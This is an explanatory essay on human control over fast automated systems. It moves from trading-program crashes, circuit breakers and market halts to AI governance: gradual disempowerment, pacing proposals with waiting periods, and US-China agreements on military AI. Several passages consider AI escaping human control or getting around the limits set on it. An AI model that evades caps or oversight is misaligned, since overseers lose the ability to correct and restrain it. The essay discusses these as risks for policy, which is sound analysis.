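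Johnson and his colleagues blamed brief crashes on crowds of competing trading programs. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found that the dominant factor is liquidity, meaning how many shares other traders are offering to buy or sell near the current price. If the only bids are for 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.99 and 1,000 at $9.90, one order to sell 300 shares at any price pushes the price down 1%, to $9.90. A person could have placed that order, so a brief crash doesn't prove that programs were competing. Whatever the cause, the crash ends before anyone can step in.

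Even a quick trader might not see the market as it is. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) maps half a second of an otherwise typical day, when trades reached the market-wide record after varying delays, sometimes in batches. Anyone relying on the record would be in the same position as Wiener's patient.

More time doesn't help people who don't understand what is wrong. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software, and an old, faulty program began buying and selling millions of shares. It ran for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight, the firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading opened, and nobody acted on them. After trading started, staff made things worse by removing the new software from the servers where it was working properly. The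 firm lost about $10 million a minute on average, so an automatic rule to stop trading after a $10 million loss would have ended the episode in about a minute, even if nobody had understood the fault.

Exchanges use rules of this kind for whole markets. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, with much of the fall coming in a few minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., a safeguard at the Chicago exchange automatically stopped trading in the main share-index futures contract for five seconds. When trading restarted, prices steadied and then recovered. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to work out what is happening, so the safeguard worked because people had written the rule in advance. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, which they could do only because the trades were reversible.

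Exchanges now slow trading in several ways:

| Rule | What triggers it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| "Speed bump" at the IEX exchange | Every incoming order | 350 millionths of a second |
| Chicago futures safeguard in 2010 | The next trades would move the price too far | 5 seconds |
| Limit on a single American share | The price stays at its limit for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Halt of the whole American share market | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, and again at 13% | 15 minutes |
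| Closure of the American share market | The index falls 20% | Rest of the day |

Only the longer halts give people time to decide what to do. The IEX delay is hundreds of times shorter than a human reaction, so it protects slow programs from fast ones but doesn't give people time to intervene. The 15-minute halts stopped American share trading four times in March 2020, when the pandemic reached Europe and America.

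Halts can also do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January traders rushed to sell before the market could close, and it shut within half an hour of opening. The government dropped the rule that evening, after four days. On one day in August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times. Many of these securities were funds that hold a basket of shares, and they were hard to value when some of those shares weren't trading.

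Even so, people steer these markets, though they are slower than the trading programs and often don't follow what the programs do. They set limits beforehand, slow trading when a limit is reached, and repair some of the damage afterwards. But the conditions are unusually favourable. Every trade has to pass through an exchange that a regulator can order to stop, prices give an immediate warning, and a short halt does little harm. AI development has no central exchange, and no single number shows when it is going wrong.

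### Power and tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general case for this kind of steering in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A trading program could be far cleverer than its owner and still be unable to lose more than she lets it risk. They also think comparing a machine with an unaided brain is misleading, because people's abilities depend on their tools, including AI. They therefore expect that people will stay in control, and that directing and supervising AI will become a growing part of human work.

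The best objection to limiting what machines may do is that the power to act makes them useful. An AI that may only suggest trades is safer than one that may make them, but it has to wait for a person, and the waiting soon accounts for most of the time a job takes. Companies that compete on speed will be tempted to remove the limit. AI tools may not speed up the person's decision either, because a supervisor who uses one AI to check another still has to decide whether to believe the checker.

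Some of the people building the machines doubt that limits on power will be enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote in November 2026 that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Judging by markets, their warning seems too pessimistic for a machine whose actions people can cap or reverse, but it is more plausible for one that can get around a cap in ways its designers never thought of.

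Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave plenty of time to write rules. In at least one industry, it has spread much faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observes that models took only four years to go from barely being able to program to writing most of the software at leading AI companies. That industry is also the one where faster work could speed up AI development.

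### Governments that work at the same speed as before

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought consider the possibility that AI will bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They argue that human institutions would not speed up with the research. A president's four-year term would then contain 40 years of change. If the 13-day Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had unfolded ten times faster, leaders would have had to settle it in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who advised President Kennedy during the crisis, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been different and much more dangerous.

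Amodei compares politicians to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Events in the autumn of 2026 seem to support the comparison. He called for new rules on 12 September, and eleven weeks later VandeHei and Allen found no new laws. If the length of the tasks AI models can complete kept doubling every 131 days, it grew by about half over that time.

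But institutions can move quickly when enough people agree. In March 2020, 16 days after the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, the United States passed a law to spend more than $2 trillion. Governments can also write rules in advance, as stock exchanges do, so that nobody has to debate them during an emergency. AI could help officials draft those rules and predict their effects. It is less likely to speed up agreement, because hearings, elections and appeals take time partly so that people can object. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is therefore strongest where the problem is new and people disagree about it. They conclude that governments should prepare for some problems now and not count on AI to solve them all later.

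### Handing over decisions one at a time

Wiener thought that a clever Greek slave must often have ended up directing his less intelligent Roman master. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how something similar could happen to a whole society without any machine rebelling:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters.
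2. As machines become better and cheaper, companies and governments need people less.
3. Whoever refuses to hand over decisions falls behind those who do.
4. So people gradually lose the influence that kept these institutions working for them.

Speed makes the third step harder to resist. A bank that takes a day to approve a loan will lose customers to one that takes a second, even if the slower bank's judgement is slightly better. Each decision to delegate may be sensible on its own, but nobody decides whether the combined result is acceptable.

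The obvious objection is that people can delegate decisions without losing control. Patients leave operations to surgeons and shareholders leave companies to managers, and both can take the decision back. People would also keep their votes and property even if nobody needed their labour. A law can prevent the race in the third step by requiring every bank to take the same care.

This is a good objection as long as people can still take the decision back in practice. A hospital that has let a program plan its operations for ten years may no longer employ anyone who can do the planning. The property and voting rights would also depend on courts and governments that used the same machines. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future and have not measured it happening. Unlike Wiener's argument, theirs would apply even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

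### Slowing the machines down

Kurzweil and Musk want to speed people up, but in 2026 many people in the AI industry asked for a way to slow the machines down. On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies released an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at release, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,171. The signers warned that automated research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they didn't ask for the slowdown itself.

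In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, on the difference between pausing and pacing. Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least not without a way to turn it off.

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing, and let independent evaluators work inside them. AI already helps to build its successors in many routine ways, such as writing code that filters data, and it is hard to say where this becomes dangerous. Amodei therefore also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an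 agency could lengthen, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable.

A simplified example shows what such a wait can do. Suppose that building a new model takes six months, and that each model doubles the speed of research. During the wait, the company carries on with the newest model it is allowed to use. The table gives the month in which it finishes each model:

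| New model | No wait | Three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 9 | 10.5 |
| 3rd | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 4th | 11.3 | 15 |
| 5th | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| 6th | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| 7th | 11.9 | 18 |

Without the three-month wait, the company would build infinitely many models within a year, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. The wait reduces that to two. But the models still come faster and faster, and by month 18 three are waiting at once. A fixed wait gives people time to study each model but doesn't limit how many they have to study. To keep the work manageable, the agency would have to lengthen the wait as research sped up.

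Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a much more detailed model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, if every improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about two months later and automation of nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

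Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everybody. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Lifland estimates that 14 days would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) is scathing. Even on what he considers an optimistic assumption, that models will take six more generations to reach a dangerous level, the waits would add up to at most 84 days. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon going 90 kilometres an hour, and says that Amodei offers to slow down to 85 when he ought to stop.

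Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. They disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. A waiting period could provide enough time if the work needs only a few extra months, but would be useful mainly as practice if it takes decades.

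Others object to who would set the pace. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and their smaller rivals can't. That worry is reasonable for audits, but less so for the waiting period, which would apply only to the most capable models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Both objections would be weaker if a public agency set the limits, as Amodei now proposes.

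In OpenAI's proposal, Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, with companies required to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This would require a way to measure how far ahead of people a machine is, and nobody has a good one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* stresses Anthropic's position that any meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of several well-funded laboratories in several countries.

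### What the United States and China have agreed

At a White House summit in September 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping urged the United States to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two countries agreed on a channel for discussing AI safety. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi repeated his appeal, but Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

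Trump and Xi seem to have agreed about military AI. The next day the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders thought humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The narrower rule might not cover a ship's defences against a single missile, which a rule for every decision would. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

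A person can also be involved in a decision without having much control over it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The crew made the decision to fire, but they had too little time and information to improve on the machine's judgment.

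Waiting is also dangerous when an attack is real, because a missile that appears 24 kilometres away and travels at 800 metres a second arrives in 30 seconds. Soldiers who expect such an attack may have to let the machine fire by itself, and decide beforehand where, when and at what it may shoot. Exchanges also control trading programs with limits set in advance, but a missile strike can't be cancelled afterwards as a trade can.
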